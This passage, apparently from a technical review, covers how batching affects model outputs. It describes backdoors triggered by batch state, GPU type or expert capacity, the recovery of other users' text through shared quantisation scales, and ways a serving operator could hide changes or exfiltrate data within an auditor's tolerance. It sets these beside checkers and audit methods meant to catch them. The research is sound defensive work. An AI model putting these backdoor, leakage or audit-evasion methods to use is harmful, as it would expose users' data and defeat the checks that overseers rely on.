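The backdoor is hard to find by inspection or ordinary testing. Get and set together added 19 operations to a Gemma graph of more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a file of 5.7 gigabytes. Ordinary test questions would not contain the secret phrase. Even with the phrase, a request run alone would have no neighbour whose output the backdoor could copy.

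Küchler and colleagues consider redistributed models the main risk, because third parties often convert models to other formats and upload them to public collections. An attacker would still not control which users share a batch, so targeting a specific person would be difficult. It would be easier to steal or change the answers of whoever was in the batch, for example in a phishing campaign.

### Proving that requests cannot mix

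As a defence, Küchler and colleagues developed the Batch Isolation Checker, which examines a model's graph before deployment. It tries to prove non-interference, which means that no user's input can influence another user's output. The checker gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation. If an output could depend on data from more than one user, the model fails the check.

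Storing a complete set of labels for every number in a large model would take a lot of memory. The checker needs to know only whether a value depends on more than one user, so it stores the smallest and largest labels that could have influenced the value. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels by the rule

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 2 has the pair (2, 2). Adding another of user 2's values leaves the pair unchanged. Fixed weights have the pair (+∞, −∞), so combining them with user 2's data also gives (2, 2). Combining data from users 1 and 3 gives (1, 3), and the unequal numbers mean that the users' data have mixed. The pair would be the same if user 2 had also contributed, but this does not affect the verdict.

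Each type of operation has its own rule for passing on labels. An activation function leaves them unchanged, while a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers in each sum. An operation that only rearranges data moves the labels the same way. The checker also marks random values, because a random number might later determine which row the program reads, and the proof has to cover every possible outcome.

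The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The server assembles batches correctly and returns each output to the right user.
- The compiler turns the graph into a program without changing what it does.
- The software that stores keys and values between steps does not mix users' data.
- The sizes of inputs and outputs contain no secrets.
- A user's position in the batch reveals nothing about their input.

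The checker does not examine timing, which could also leak information. It proves non-interference only for the exact input dimensions it analysed, including the batch size. Küchler and colleagues warn that a backdoor might activate only at certain input sizes, so an operator has to check every model variant they deploy.

Non-interference also does not guarantee batch invariance. The checker analyses which data can influence an output, but not the order in which a kernel adds numbers, so a model that passes could still give the same request different bits at different batch sizes. The proof does rule out a direct leak like the one in the tampered graph.

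Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files in the ONNX format from 519 public repositories on Hugging Face. It proved 361 files free of interference for the dimensions tested and found leakage in 269. All the leaks came from dynamic quantisation with a shared scale, which spreads every user's label to every value in the array. These models had no deliberate backdoor.

The other 1,050 files received neither result. The checker requires the size of every array and a rule for every operation, which probably excluded many of them. The figure of 269 files is therefore a count of leaks found, not an estimate of how common leaks are among public models. The analysis took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, so running time is not a serious obstacle. A bigger limitation is that it works only on fixed graphs and does not yet cover models whose operations are determined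 at run time.

### Exploiting a shared quantisation scale

In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered text through a shared scale on three small language models. Küchler and colleagues had earlier thought that the leaks they had found might be difficult to exploit. All three models are dense, so shared scales are an exception to Yona and colleagues' earlier claim that it is essentially impossible for one user's data to affect another user's output in an ordinary dense model.

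The attack takes place during decode, when each step processes one new token from the attacker and one from the victim in a batch of two. The victim's token affects the scale, which slightly changes the probabilities in the attacker's own output. Using a copy of the model, the attacker repeats the step with different candidate tokens in the victim's place until the result matches the one from the server. The attacker needs to see only the log-probability of the top token in their own output. Trying likely continuations first shortens the search.

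Foerster and colleagues made 100 attempts for each combination of model and text, with secret sequences of up to 20 tokens and a limit of four hours per attempt.

| Model | Secret text | Attempts finished | Tokens recovered in finished attempts | Average candidates tried per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
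| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The recovery rates exclude attempts that timed out, so they overstate the attack's reliability. TinyStories-1M was trained only on children's stories and predicted other text poorly, which slowed the search. The model should usually predict a victim's answer better than text from another source, because it generated that answer itself. But the largest model tested has 135 million weights, and these results do not show how well the attack would scale to models with many billions.

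A similar attack on image classifiers identified the victim's image in every attempt with two deep networks, as long as the attacker's collection of candidates included that image. When it didn't, the best candidate had the right class in only 10% to 16% of attempts, compared with 10% by chance.

On a public server, the attacker would have to share a batch with the victim for many steps. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the attacker could submit N − 1 identical requests to a batch of N, which recreates the case of one attacker and one victim. This would be difficult on a busy server, where other users' requests can join the batch at any time.

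The attack also needs very precise measurements, because a candidate counted as a match only if its log-probability was within one millionth of the server's value. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial provider 20 times at temperature 0, the log-probabilities varied noticeably. Ordinary rounding differences may therefore hide the signal. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this source of noise but leave the shared scale in place, so they could make the attack easier. This is an inference from how the attack works; Foerster and colleagues did not test it.

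Giving each token its own scale removes the leak. Foerster and colleagues report that many serving configurations already do this, but vLLM's online 8-bit floating-point mode used one scale for the whole array by default. So did the dynamic quantisation tools of PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, and SGLang offered a shared scale as an option. Separate scales can also be faster on a GPU.

Load-dependent rounding may also reveal something about other requests running at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that attackers might be able to use varying outputs to estimate a provider's batch size or load.

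### Preparing a model for a rounding difference

Rounding normally changes an answer only when the leading candidates happen to be nearly tied. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's supplier can create such a near-tie for an input of their choice. The model then classifies that input correctly on one type of GPU and wrongly on another. A company that develops on one type and deploys on another could investigate the wrong answer on its development machines and find nothing unusual.

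The attacker first adjusts the weights until the two leading classes have almost equal logits for the chosen input. The attacker then finds small changes that cause the two GPUs to choose different classes because of rounding. Some of these changes only reorder the weights, so they would have no effect in exact arithmetic. Others alter a few bits of the weights. The attacker needs access to both types of GPU to test the result, and must keep the model's overall accuracy close to its original level.

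Möller and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers and five NVIDIA GPU configurations, using 100 randomly chosen images for each pair of configurations. In float32, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every case except ResNet-18 on an ordinary A100 and an A100 divided into virtual GPUs, where the results were identical bit for bit and left no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

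The attack has a high success rate even in float32, because the attacker makes the tie closer to match the smaller rounding differences. In the results of Yuan and colleagues, this format removed nearly all differences. Higher precision therefore protects against accidental changes but not against a model prepared in this way.

The attack affects only the chosen input and very similar versions of it. Möller and colleagues could prepare a model for up to four unrelated images with a success rate above 50%, but the attack became ineffective with more. They ran their main experiments at a batch size of one to exclude rounding differences due to batching.

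They then tested whether changing the batch size would disable the backdoor. They filled batches of various sizes with copies of the chosen image and counted how often the two GPUs still disagreed, comparing every row on one GPU with every row on the other. Depending on the model, the GPUs and the batch size, the success rate stayed near 100% or fell to about 50%, 20% or almost zero. They conclude that varying the batch size is not a reliable defence.

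This experiment also shows that changing the batch size could change the predicted class of the chosen image in these altered models. The two GPUs produced different predictions when the image ran alone, so whenever their predictions matched in a larger batch, at least one prediction must have changed. The attackers had not selected the batch sizes at which this happened, so it was a side effect they did not control.

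Other defences worked better. Running a float32 model partly in a 16-bit format reduced the attack success rate, and a little further training on clean images brought it close to zero.

| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | About 25% | About 10% | About 20% |
| One training step | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three training steps | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

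Möller and colleagues recommend further training because it moves the weights away from the prepared tie. Adding noise to the input also works if the noise is large enough, but the backdoor survived changes of up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps in the number format.

The attack is realistic in that many organisations run models from public collections on several types of GPU. It is less useful to an attacker who cannot predict the exact input they want the model to misclassify. *FloatDoor* (2026) extends platform-triggered backdoors to language models and removes this restriction by using training to amplify the rounding differences between platforms into a signal inside the model that is available for any input.

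### Batch size as the trigger

At least one published attack uses batch size as a trigger condition, but it works through expert capacity rather than rounding. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts image classifiers. The attacker supplies the model along with the code and settings that assign tokens to experts. The backdoor activates only when an image contains a small bright patch and the batch is large.

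One layer of the altered model is trained to associate the patch with a wrong class. A later layer is trained to cancel this association, which works properly only if the later layer's experts process most of the tokens they receive. The attacker's settings give that layer enough capacity in small batches but much less in large ones. Many tokens in a large batch therefore skip its experts, and the wrong class reaches the output.

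The table shows how often images with the patch received the attacker's chosen class. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and ImageNet-100 contains photographs from 100 classes.

| Model and images | Batches of up to 32 | Batches of 128 | Loss of accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 8.9% | 87.0% | 1.3 points |
| V-MoE, GTSRB | 8.4% | 81.6% | 0.7 points |
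| Swin-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 3.1% | 83.6% | 1.0 point |
| Swin-MoE, GTSRB | 8.5% | 76.1% | 0.6 points |

In Zou and colleagues' data, the overflow depends on the attacker's settings, although they describe it as a natural result of large batches. In another test, on ImageNet-100, they kept the batch size at 64 and varied the capacity factor, which scales the number of tokens that each expert accepts. They also compared the standard order of assigning tokens with one that drops the most important tokens first.

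| Capacity factor | V-MoE, standard order | V-MoE, attacker's order | Swin-MoE, standard order | Swin-MoE, attacker's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.80 | 8.9% | 14.8% | 3.1% | 34.3% |
| 0.50 | 36.8% | 55.3% | 16.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.30 | 69.4% | 87.0% | 42.0% | 83.6% |

With a capacity factor of 0.30 and the attacker's order, a batch of 64 gives exactly the success rates reported for a batch of 128. With a factor of 0.80 and the standard order, its success rates match those for small batches. Batch size therefore seems to matter only because the settings change with it. If the factor stayed constant, each expert's capacity would grow in proportion to the batch, so a larger batch would not by itself cause more overflow.

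The order of assignment also has to change with the batch size. If the attacker's order applied to small batches too, the backdoor in Swin-MoE would succeed 34.3% of the time instead of 3.1%, making it much easier to discover.

Zou and colleagues ran four established backdoor detectors on the altered models, using batches of 32 and a capacity factor of 1.05. None identified the backdoor, though two runs flagged a class that the attacker had not chosen. The researchers recommend testing a range of batch sizes and capacity settings, including some that make experts overflow.

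An operator could also look for rules in the supplied code that change capacity or token order with the batch size, or replace those rules with fixed settings. Such rules might not look suspicious, because developers sometimes reduce the capacity of image models to save time. The attack works only if the operator uses the supplier's settings and runs large batches, and the attacker can place the patch in the image. Zou and colleagues did not test language models.

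No published attack appears to use batch-dependent rounding as a deliberate trigger. Such an attack seems possible, judging from the hardware attack, because changing the batch size already changed some answers in Möller and colleagues' models. But the trigger would probably be harder to control than the GPU type, since some batch sizes produce identical bits and continuous batching can change the batch size at every step of an answer. Batch-invariant kernels would remove the trigger.

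## What an auditor must know to reproduce an output

An auditor can check a logged answer by rerunning the request and comparing the results. If they differ, the auditor has to decide whether the cause is harmless rounding or a different model, setting or computation. Such checks are useful even when nobody is cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, although it kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts.

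Auditors usually pass the prompt and the logged answer through the model together, as if the whole text were a prompt, and compare results at each position. The text is fixed, so an early difference can't change later tokens. If the auditor generated the answer again instead, one changed token could alter everything after it, so comparing the two complete texts would be of little use. The single pass is also faster than generating the answer again, since prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. But it has a different shape from the steps that produced the answer, so even an honestly generated answer will show rounding differences. The auditor can either accept differences up to some tolerance or try to repeat the original computation exactly.

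### Checking within a tolerance

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare some of the model's activations:

1. Every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer, together with their positions.
2. The operator compresses them into a record of 258 bytes and sends it with the answer.
3. The auditor recomputes the same layer and compares its largest values with the record.
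4. In bfloat16, the auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent (the part of the number that sets its size). The auditor also rejects it if the remaining digits differ by more than 10 steps on average, or by a median of more than 8.

The method uses large values because rounding affects them least. Small values often result from large numbers that nearly cancel, so a slight change in the order of additions can alter them completely.

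In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs with different GPUs, numbers of GPUs and attention kernels produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs produced at least 67 when the operator secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 when the operator used a different model. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the error statistics from their own experiments, so this is not an independent estimate of the error rate.

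The TOPLOC paper predicts that its method will struggle to detect small changes, such as slight further training or a minor edit to the prompt. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was too small to detect reliably across different hardware. TOPLOC also can't show which model wrote the text, because an operator could generate the answer with a small model, run it once through the large one and submit the resulting activations. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on machines outside the developers' control, therefore combines TOPLOC with separate checks on sampling. The system checks randomly chosen answers and penalises operators whose answers fail.

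Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens directly. Many engines sample by adding random noise to each logit and taking the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which the seed determines. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise and predict the token. The score for each position is the highest total minus the total of the token the operator returned.

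Suppose the auditor's totals for three tokens are 20.10, 20.08 and 17.10. The score is 0 if the operator returned the first token, 0.02 if it returned the second and 3 if it returned the third. Rounding could explain a score of 0.02, but a score of 3 is hard to explain that way. The auditor caps very large scores and averages over many tokens, because a single token is rarely conclusive. When honest operators and the auditor used the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched exactly.

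The table shows how well the average score separated honest runs from four altered ones on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The measure is the probability that an altered sample scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| What the operator changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Over 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
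| Keys and values stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Like TOPLOC, it can't check how the operator chose the tokens.

These results depend on which setups the auditor counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the engine, but did not vary batch size separately. When the auditor's hardware and software matched the operator's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small temperature change. But the same model run honestly in Hugging Face's library scored 0.06 on average, higher than the 0.05 for the 4-bit version in vLLM. They left this library out of their main comparison for the model. An auditor who accepted the library's outputs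 as honest would need a tolerance wide enough to admit the 4-bit model too.

An auditor can also mistake an honest model for a malicious one. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* found that Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit models as malicious when the auditor had calibrated it at full precision. Calibrating it at 4-bit precision removed the false alarms, and the test still caught every malicious model tried.

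### What a tolerance can hide

An operator who knows the tolerance can try to keep any changes within it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) acknowledges this and treats any change within its calibrated error budget as rounding noise. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues object that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against deliberate exploitation.

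The available experiments give conflicting results on how serious this is. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) gave each operation in a model its own tolerance, then searched for small changes that would alter the output while staying within every tolerance. The attack never succeeded when they used tolerances measured on several GPUs, even after they tripled them. It succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B when they used tolerances from worst-case rounding theory, which were 100 to 1,000 times looser for language models and similar networks.

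*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that in bfloat16, malicious changes to the activations fell within or close to the range of honest errors, so almost no threshold could catch them without many false alarms. Number format probably explains much of why Yao and colleagues got a more reassuring result, because they ran their models in float32, where honest errors are far smaller. Finding such a change also takes time, but an operator usually has to answer within seconds.

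An operator can also use the tolerance to hide information or work without making the answer wrong. A compromised server could encode secret data in its choice between nearly tied tokens. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a check of this kind would slow such a leak at least 200-fold. Cankaya is also concerned that an operator could add unreported requests to a batch. These change the reported answers only through rounding differences, which a tolerance is meant to accept.

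### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya therefore proposes to remove the tolerance. Because ordinary engines repeat their results exactly under fixed conditions, apart from a few kernels with atomic additions, an auditor who knows those conditions should get the same bits. The proposal is meant for settings with little trust, such as an agreement between rival states to restrain AI development. The operator would record:

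- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used for serving
- how the model is spread over several GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
- all software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

The list covers only the arithmetic. To reproduce a sampled answer, the auditor also needs the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed.

The first four items rarely change while a server runs. Cankaya argues that the fifth adds only one integer per pass, a negligible burden. Luo and colleagues measured a typical decode step of 6.7 milliseconds. At that speed, a server makes about 150 passes a second, so storing a four-byte integer for each pass takes about 52 megabytes a day.

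Instead of storing the activations, the operator could store a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes completely if any input bit changes) of one late activation vector. One vector would be enough because it depends on most of the earlier computation. A hash shows only whether two results are identical, so if a single entry in the log is wrong, the hashes will differ and the auditor can't tell a clerical error from a different model.

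An auditor can repeat the computation on the same type of GPU or imitate that GPU in software. Cankaya built an emulator that runs on ordinary CPUs and reproduces every rounding step. It copies how each generation of tensor cores aligns and truncates products before adding them, and the order in which each kernel combines the results. GPUs also approximate some functions, such as exponentials, with built-in tables. Cankaya recorded the exponential's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

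For Qwen3-4B, the emulator matched every intermediate value of a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) on four types of GPU. It also matched all 71 million values compared in an attention block with a 4,000-token text on an A100, and a pass through the complete model with texts of 32 and 250 tokens. The main failure was on an H100 with a 100-token text. cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel whose order of additions Cankaya had not worked out, and 37.9% of the results of one matrix multiplication differed.

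The reported emulator tests vary the GPU, the matrix library and the length of the text, but not the batch size. They also leave out mixture-of-experts models, chips from other manufacturers and training. Cankaya inspected the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no new kind of arithmetic, so extending the emulator to such models is plausible but untested.

Badash and colleagues provide independent evidence that an auditor can reproduce the arithmetic of tensor cores, the hardest part. In one of their examples, the same four products add up to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. They inferred the rounding rules of three GPU generations by testing carefully chosen inputs, then reproduced 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplications on a CPU without error. But their method covers only matrix multiplication, and the auditor still needs to know how the serving software ordered the work.

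Emulation is slow, so the auditor would check a random sample. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how many records there are. Cankaya calculates that doing this many checks in a day, at about 6,000 tokens each and for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would need the raw arithmetic capacity of about three large server CPUs. The emulator's overhead would raise this at least tenfold. These figures are estimates, not timings of a working audit.

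### When the batch size is not enough

The argument that one integer is enough is strongest for a dense model whose decode steps contain no prompts. Cankaya notes an exception when a pass mixes prefill and decode, because the operator must then also record each request's phase and length. Other common features of serving engines require the operator to record even more information.

Qi and colleagues in effect tested this argument directly by keeping the number of requests in a batch constant and changing only the companions of one request. With ordinary padding, only 52.59% of pairs of runs produced the same text for that request. The companions' lengths had changed how much padding it received and where its tokens sat in the array. All pairs matched when the same comparison was run with BlockLock, which fixes the shape of the group, and with the CoRun-style baseline, so random variation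 is unlikely to explain the mismatches under ordinary padding. In a related test with 188 requests to use software tools, changing the shape of the batch changed the generated command in two cases.

Even without padding, if an attention kernel's splits depended on the lengths of all the requests, an auditor could not determine them from the batch size alone. The table lists what an operator would have to add to the log in these and other cases, based on the mechanisms described earlier.

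| Feature of the server | What to log besides the batch size | Does the auditor need other users' text? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed prefill and decode, or prompts cut into chunks | The phase of each request and the number of its tokens in each pass | No |
| Attention splits chosen by length | The length of every request's stored text | No |
| Padding | The padded shape and the position of the request in it | No |
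| Prefix caching | How many tokens came from the cache, and which earlier passes computed them | No |
| A quantisation scale shared by the batch | Every scale that the engine calculated | To check that the scales are true |
| Limited expert capacity | Which experts processed each token, or the whole batch in order | To check that the experts were full |
| Batch statistics | The mean and variance of every channel, and the current weights if the model adapts | To check that the statistics are true |

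The first three rows add little data. An operator doesn't need to log the length of a request's stored text at every step. The text grows by one token per decode step, so its length can be calculated from a log of when the request joined and left and how the engine divided its prompt.

Prefix caching can make an output depend on earlier batches, because the server reuses keys and values computed for an earlier request that began with the same text. To reproduce those values bit for bit, the auditor needs the log of the batch in which they were computed, and possibly of an even earlier one if that request also used the cache. An operator could reduce the number of logs needed by storing a copy of the cached values, or by turning caching off for requests that might be audited.

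Each token in an answer also depends on the batches that processed the earlier tokens. The stored keys and values for token 400 may come from a step with 12 requests, and those for token 401 from a step with 15. The auditor therefore can't reproduce the bits with one fast pass over the finished text, and has to repeat the steps in order, using the original batch shape for each.

Functional dependence causes a more serious problem, because an auditor may be able to use a logged value but not check it. Suppose the log records that an expert dropped a token because the expert was full. The auditor can leave out that expert's contribution and match the output exactly. But an operator who had skipped the expert to save computation could make the same entry. The auditor would need the other tokens in the batch to check whether the expert was full.

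### Other users' inputs

One remedy Cankaya offers is to record whole batches instead of single requests. The operator would then have to keep every user's prompts and answers, and an auditor checking one answer would see those of unrelated people. If 64 requests of similar length run at once, with new ones joining as others finish, each overlaps with about 126 others. With a limit on expert capacity, the text of those 126 might still not be enough to reproduce the answer, because their internal values depend on requests that shared earlier steps with them. An exact replay might therefore have to start from the last moment when the server was empty.

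When only rounding is involved, an auditor can reproduce an output without the text of the neighbouring requests. Cankaya found that the words in those requests never affected the bits computed for the observed request, so an auditor could fill the batch with dummy text of the right lengths. In a mixture-of-experts model, dummy text would send different numbers of tokens to each expert than the original text did, so the auditor would first have to confirm that this does not change the result.

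Logging a summary in place of the text may not protect privacy. Foerster and colleagues recovered another user's words from the effect of a shared quantisation scale on a single log-probability. A log of the scales themselves would give an auditor who has the model's weights a more direct version of that signal.

An operator could instead run the auditor's program on its own premises and release only the verdict, though both sides would then have to trust that program. Auditing only servers without functional dependence would be simpler. Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker can prove for some models that no user's data affects another user's output, which would also show that an auditor doesn't need the other users' inputs.

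### Rounding as a fingerprint

If different set-ups produce different rounding errors, the errors also carry information about the set-up. An auditor could try several GPUs, kernels and batch sizes and see which combination reproduces the logged bits. Cankaya regards this as an advantage of ordinary kernels over batch-invariant ones, which would leave no trace of the batch size in the output. Cankaya also suggests that an agreement could require operators to use kernels that are sensitive to whatever the auditor wants to verify.

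How much an auditor can learn from the fingerprint depends on whether they can replay the computation exactly. Cankaya also measured what an auditor could detect when replaying answers on a different type of GPU. Each value in the table is the difference caused by a false claim divided by the difference caused by the change of GPU alone, so a value near 1 means the auditor can't detect the false claim.

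| What the operator misreported | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two 4-bit formats stored the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Attention kernel | 10.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Whether a particular 4-bit matrix kernel was on | 0.99 | 0.95 | No |
| Batch size, for nine sizes from 1 to 17 | 1.08 | 1.03 | No |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not reported | No |

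An auditor with the wrong GPU and no emulator thus cannot detect the batch size. The auditor also could not detect it on the right GPU when replaying a generated answer in one prefill pass, where the ratio was 0.98. A tolerance-based check that works this way is therefore unlikely to reveal how many requests the operator was really processing.

Even an exact replay can leave several batch sizes possible, because some sizes give the same bits. If batches of 4 and 5 gave the same bits, an operator could hide a fifth request. An auditor could reduce this problem by checking many steps with texts of different lengths, since which batch sizes match changes with length.

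Rounding also identifies the hardware only partly. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, and two versions of the H100 matched both each other and the newer H200. The A40 and L40S each differed from all the others. An auditor can therefore use rounding to distinguish kinds of tensor core, but not to detect that an operator reported H100s while running H200s.

### Checking a model through an API

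Most customers have no log and see only what the API returns. Some APIs accept a seed or return a version fingerprint, a code that identifies the provider's current system. In the formula y = F(x, s; M, D; B), a seed fixes s and a fingerprint can at best identify the model M and the deployment D, but neither fixes the batch state B. A customer can therefore send the same prompt with the same seed, see the same fingerprint and still get a different text, even if the provider has changed nothing.

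A seed is useful for verification if the auditor knows how the provider turns it into random noise. vLLM's sampling code is public, so an auditor can copy it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models adopt a common sampling method, or at least offer one alongside their own.

Without a known seed, a customer can compare the distribution of answers with that of a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests for model substitution:

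- Model Equality Testing collects answers from the API and from the trusted copy and measures how similar they are, character by character or token by token. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other.
- The Rank-based Uniformity Test takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the trusted copy. It then ranks the API's answer among them using the copy's token probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

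These tests tolerate harmless variation because they don't require any particular text. A rounding difference usually replaces one plausible continuation with another, which should hardly change the distribution over many prompts. This tolerance also makes the tests less sensitive. The rank-based test could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original, whereas Token-DiFR could within a few thousand tokens.

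A simpler statistic, the average probability that the trusted copy gives to the returned tokens, also works without a seed. But it needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes, such as quantisation. An operator can also defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original's, the test did little better than chance.

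Token-DiFR needs no seed at temperature 0, because the auditor only has to check whether the provider chose the token with the highest logit. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this check to test five public providers of Llama-3.1-8B, with 2,000 prompts and about half a million output tokens per provider. They compared each provider's score with the scores of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model. Groq's score was close to that of the 16-bit version, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. The scores of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from that of the 16-bit version.

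A provider could get a high score without having substituted a worse model. Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference from the reference. The auditor has to rule out such causes before concluding that the weights differ. A low score at temperature 0 is also inconclusive, because a dishonest provider could serve the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

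All these tests require a trusted copy of the model, so customers can't use them to check a model whose weights are secret. The provider could run them on its own traffic, or give an outside auditor access to the weights. To reproduce individual answers exactly, the auditor would also need the provider's record of the batches.

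## What small-batch tests show about behaviour in large batches

Evaluators often test a model by sending it one prompt at a time, then apply the result to a service that processes many requests together. They might report a 98% refusal rate on harmful requests without giving the batch size, because they assume it makes no difference. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why the output varies with the batch.

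### What the inference assumes

Let r(B) be the share of test prompts that a model answers acceptably in batch state B. The evaluator measures r with each prompt running alone. Users get the average over the server's traffic:

R = Σ P(B) r(B)

On a batch-invariant server, r(B) is the same for every B, so the batch adds no error to the evaluator's result.

When rounding depends on batch size, one refusal in a small-batch test does not guarantee that the service will refuse the same prompt. The overall rate in the test can still hold for the service if few prompts are close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, or if changes in opposite directions cancel out. Cancelling is enough for a mathematics score, but it is less reassuring for refusals, because an unnecessary refusal in one conversation does not make up for a harmful answer in another.

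With functional dependence, a test on single inputs does not limit r(B). When Oncescu and colleagues let requests share experts, Qwen3-235B solved few programming problems when each was run alone, but most of them when each was run in a batch of 16. An evaluator has to know about such a setting before drawing conclusions from single-input tests.

### Kadadekar's four studies

Kadadekar tested whether batching changes refusals and other safety behaviour by giving models the same prompts alone and in batches. All the studies used greedy decoding. Several technical reports, beginning with Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), describe the same experiments in more detail, but they have not had outside peer review.

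| Study | Question | Models | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Do labels change with batch size? | 3 | 31,410 scored answers |
| B | Do other models behave the same way? | 15 in the pooled analysis | 127,224 records |
| C | Do the contents of neighbouring requests matter? | 3 | 14,250 records |
| D | Do batch-invariant kernels remove the flips? | The 3 from Study A | 55 cases, each with two sets of kernels |

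Study A used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its main experiment compared running each prompt alone with running it in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The safety prompts were direct harmful requests, disguised ones (jailbreaks), and questions that test for bias or false beliefs. Multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning served as capability controls, to show how often batching changes answers unrelated to safety.

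The safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons and the capability label in 0.14%. The safety figure may overstate how often behaviour changed, because the program that scored refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't" and could count a refusal worded differently as compliance. One reviewer read 63 cases in which the label had changed and found a real change of behaviour in only 17.

The appendices to *Conclusive Report 138-143* give examples of both real flips and scoring errors. In one real flip, Llama-3.2-3B refused to explain lock picking when the prompt ran alone but explained it in a batch of eight. In one scoring error, the batched answer says that making explosives is dangerous and illegal, then starts to describe the chemistry. The appendices count this as a refusal, but another reviewer might well call it compliance. There was only one reviewer, so how often reviewers would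 disagree on such cases was not measured.

The difference between safety and capability may also reflect answer length. In a later repeat of Study A, *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) found that safety prompts took roughly three to five times as long to answer as the multiple-choice questions. The most likely reason is that the safety answers were longer, and longer answers have more chances to diverge.

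"Safety" here also covers more than refusals. In that repeat, direct harmful requests produced no flips in 390 comparisons, and most of the flips came from questions on truthfulness and bias. The study is therefore better evidence about borderline answers in general than about refusals of plainly harmful requests.

Study B found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than capability. Across 15 models, safety labels changed in 0.75% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.80%, a ratio of 0.94. The two studies also differed in the direction of the safety changes. In Study A, after some scoring errors were removed, 26 changes made the answer less safe and 18 made it safer. In Study B, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

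The models differed widely, with safety flip rates from 0% to 2.39%. The method used to train a model's safety behaviour did not detectably predict its rate, but 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The share of texts that changed at all predicted the rate better, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label cannot change unless the text does. Nobody reviewed the flips in Study B by hand, so the true rates are probably lower.

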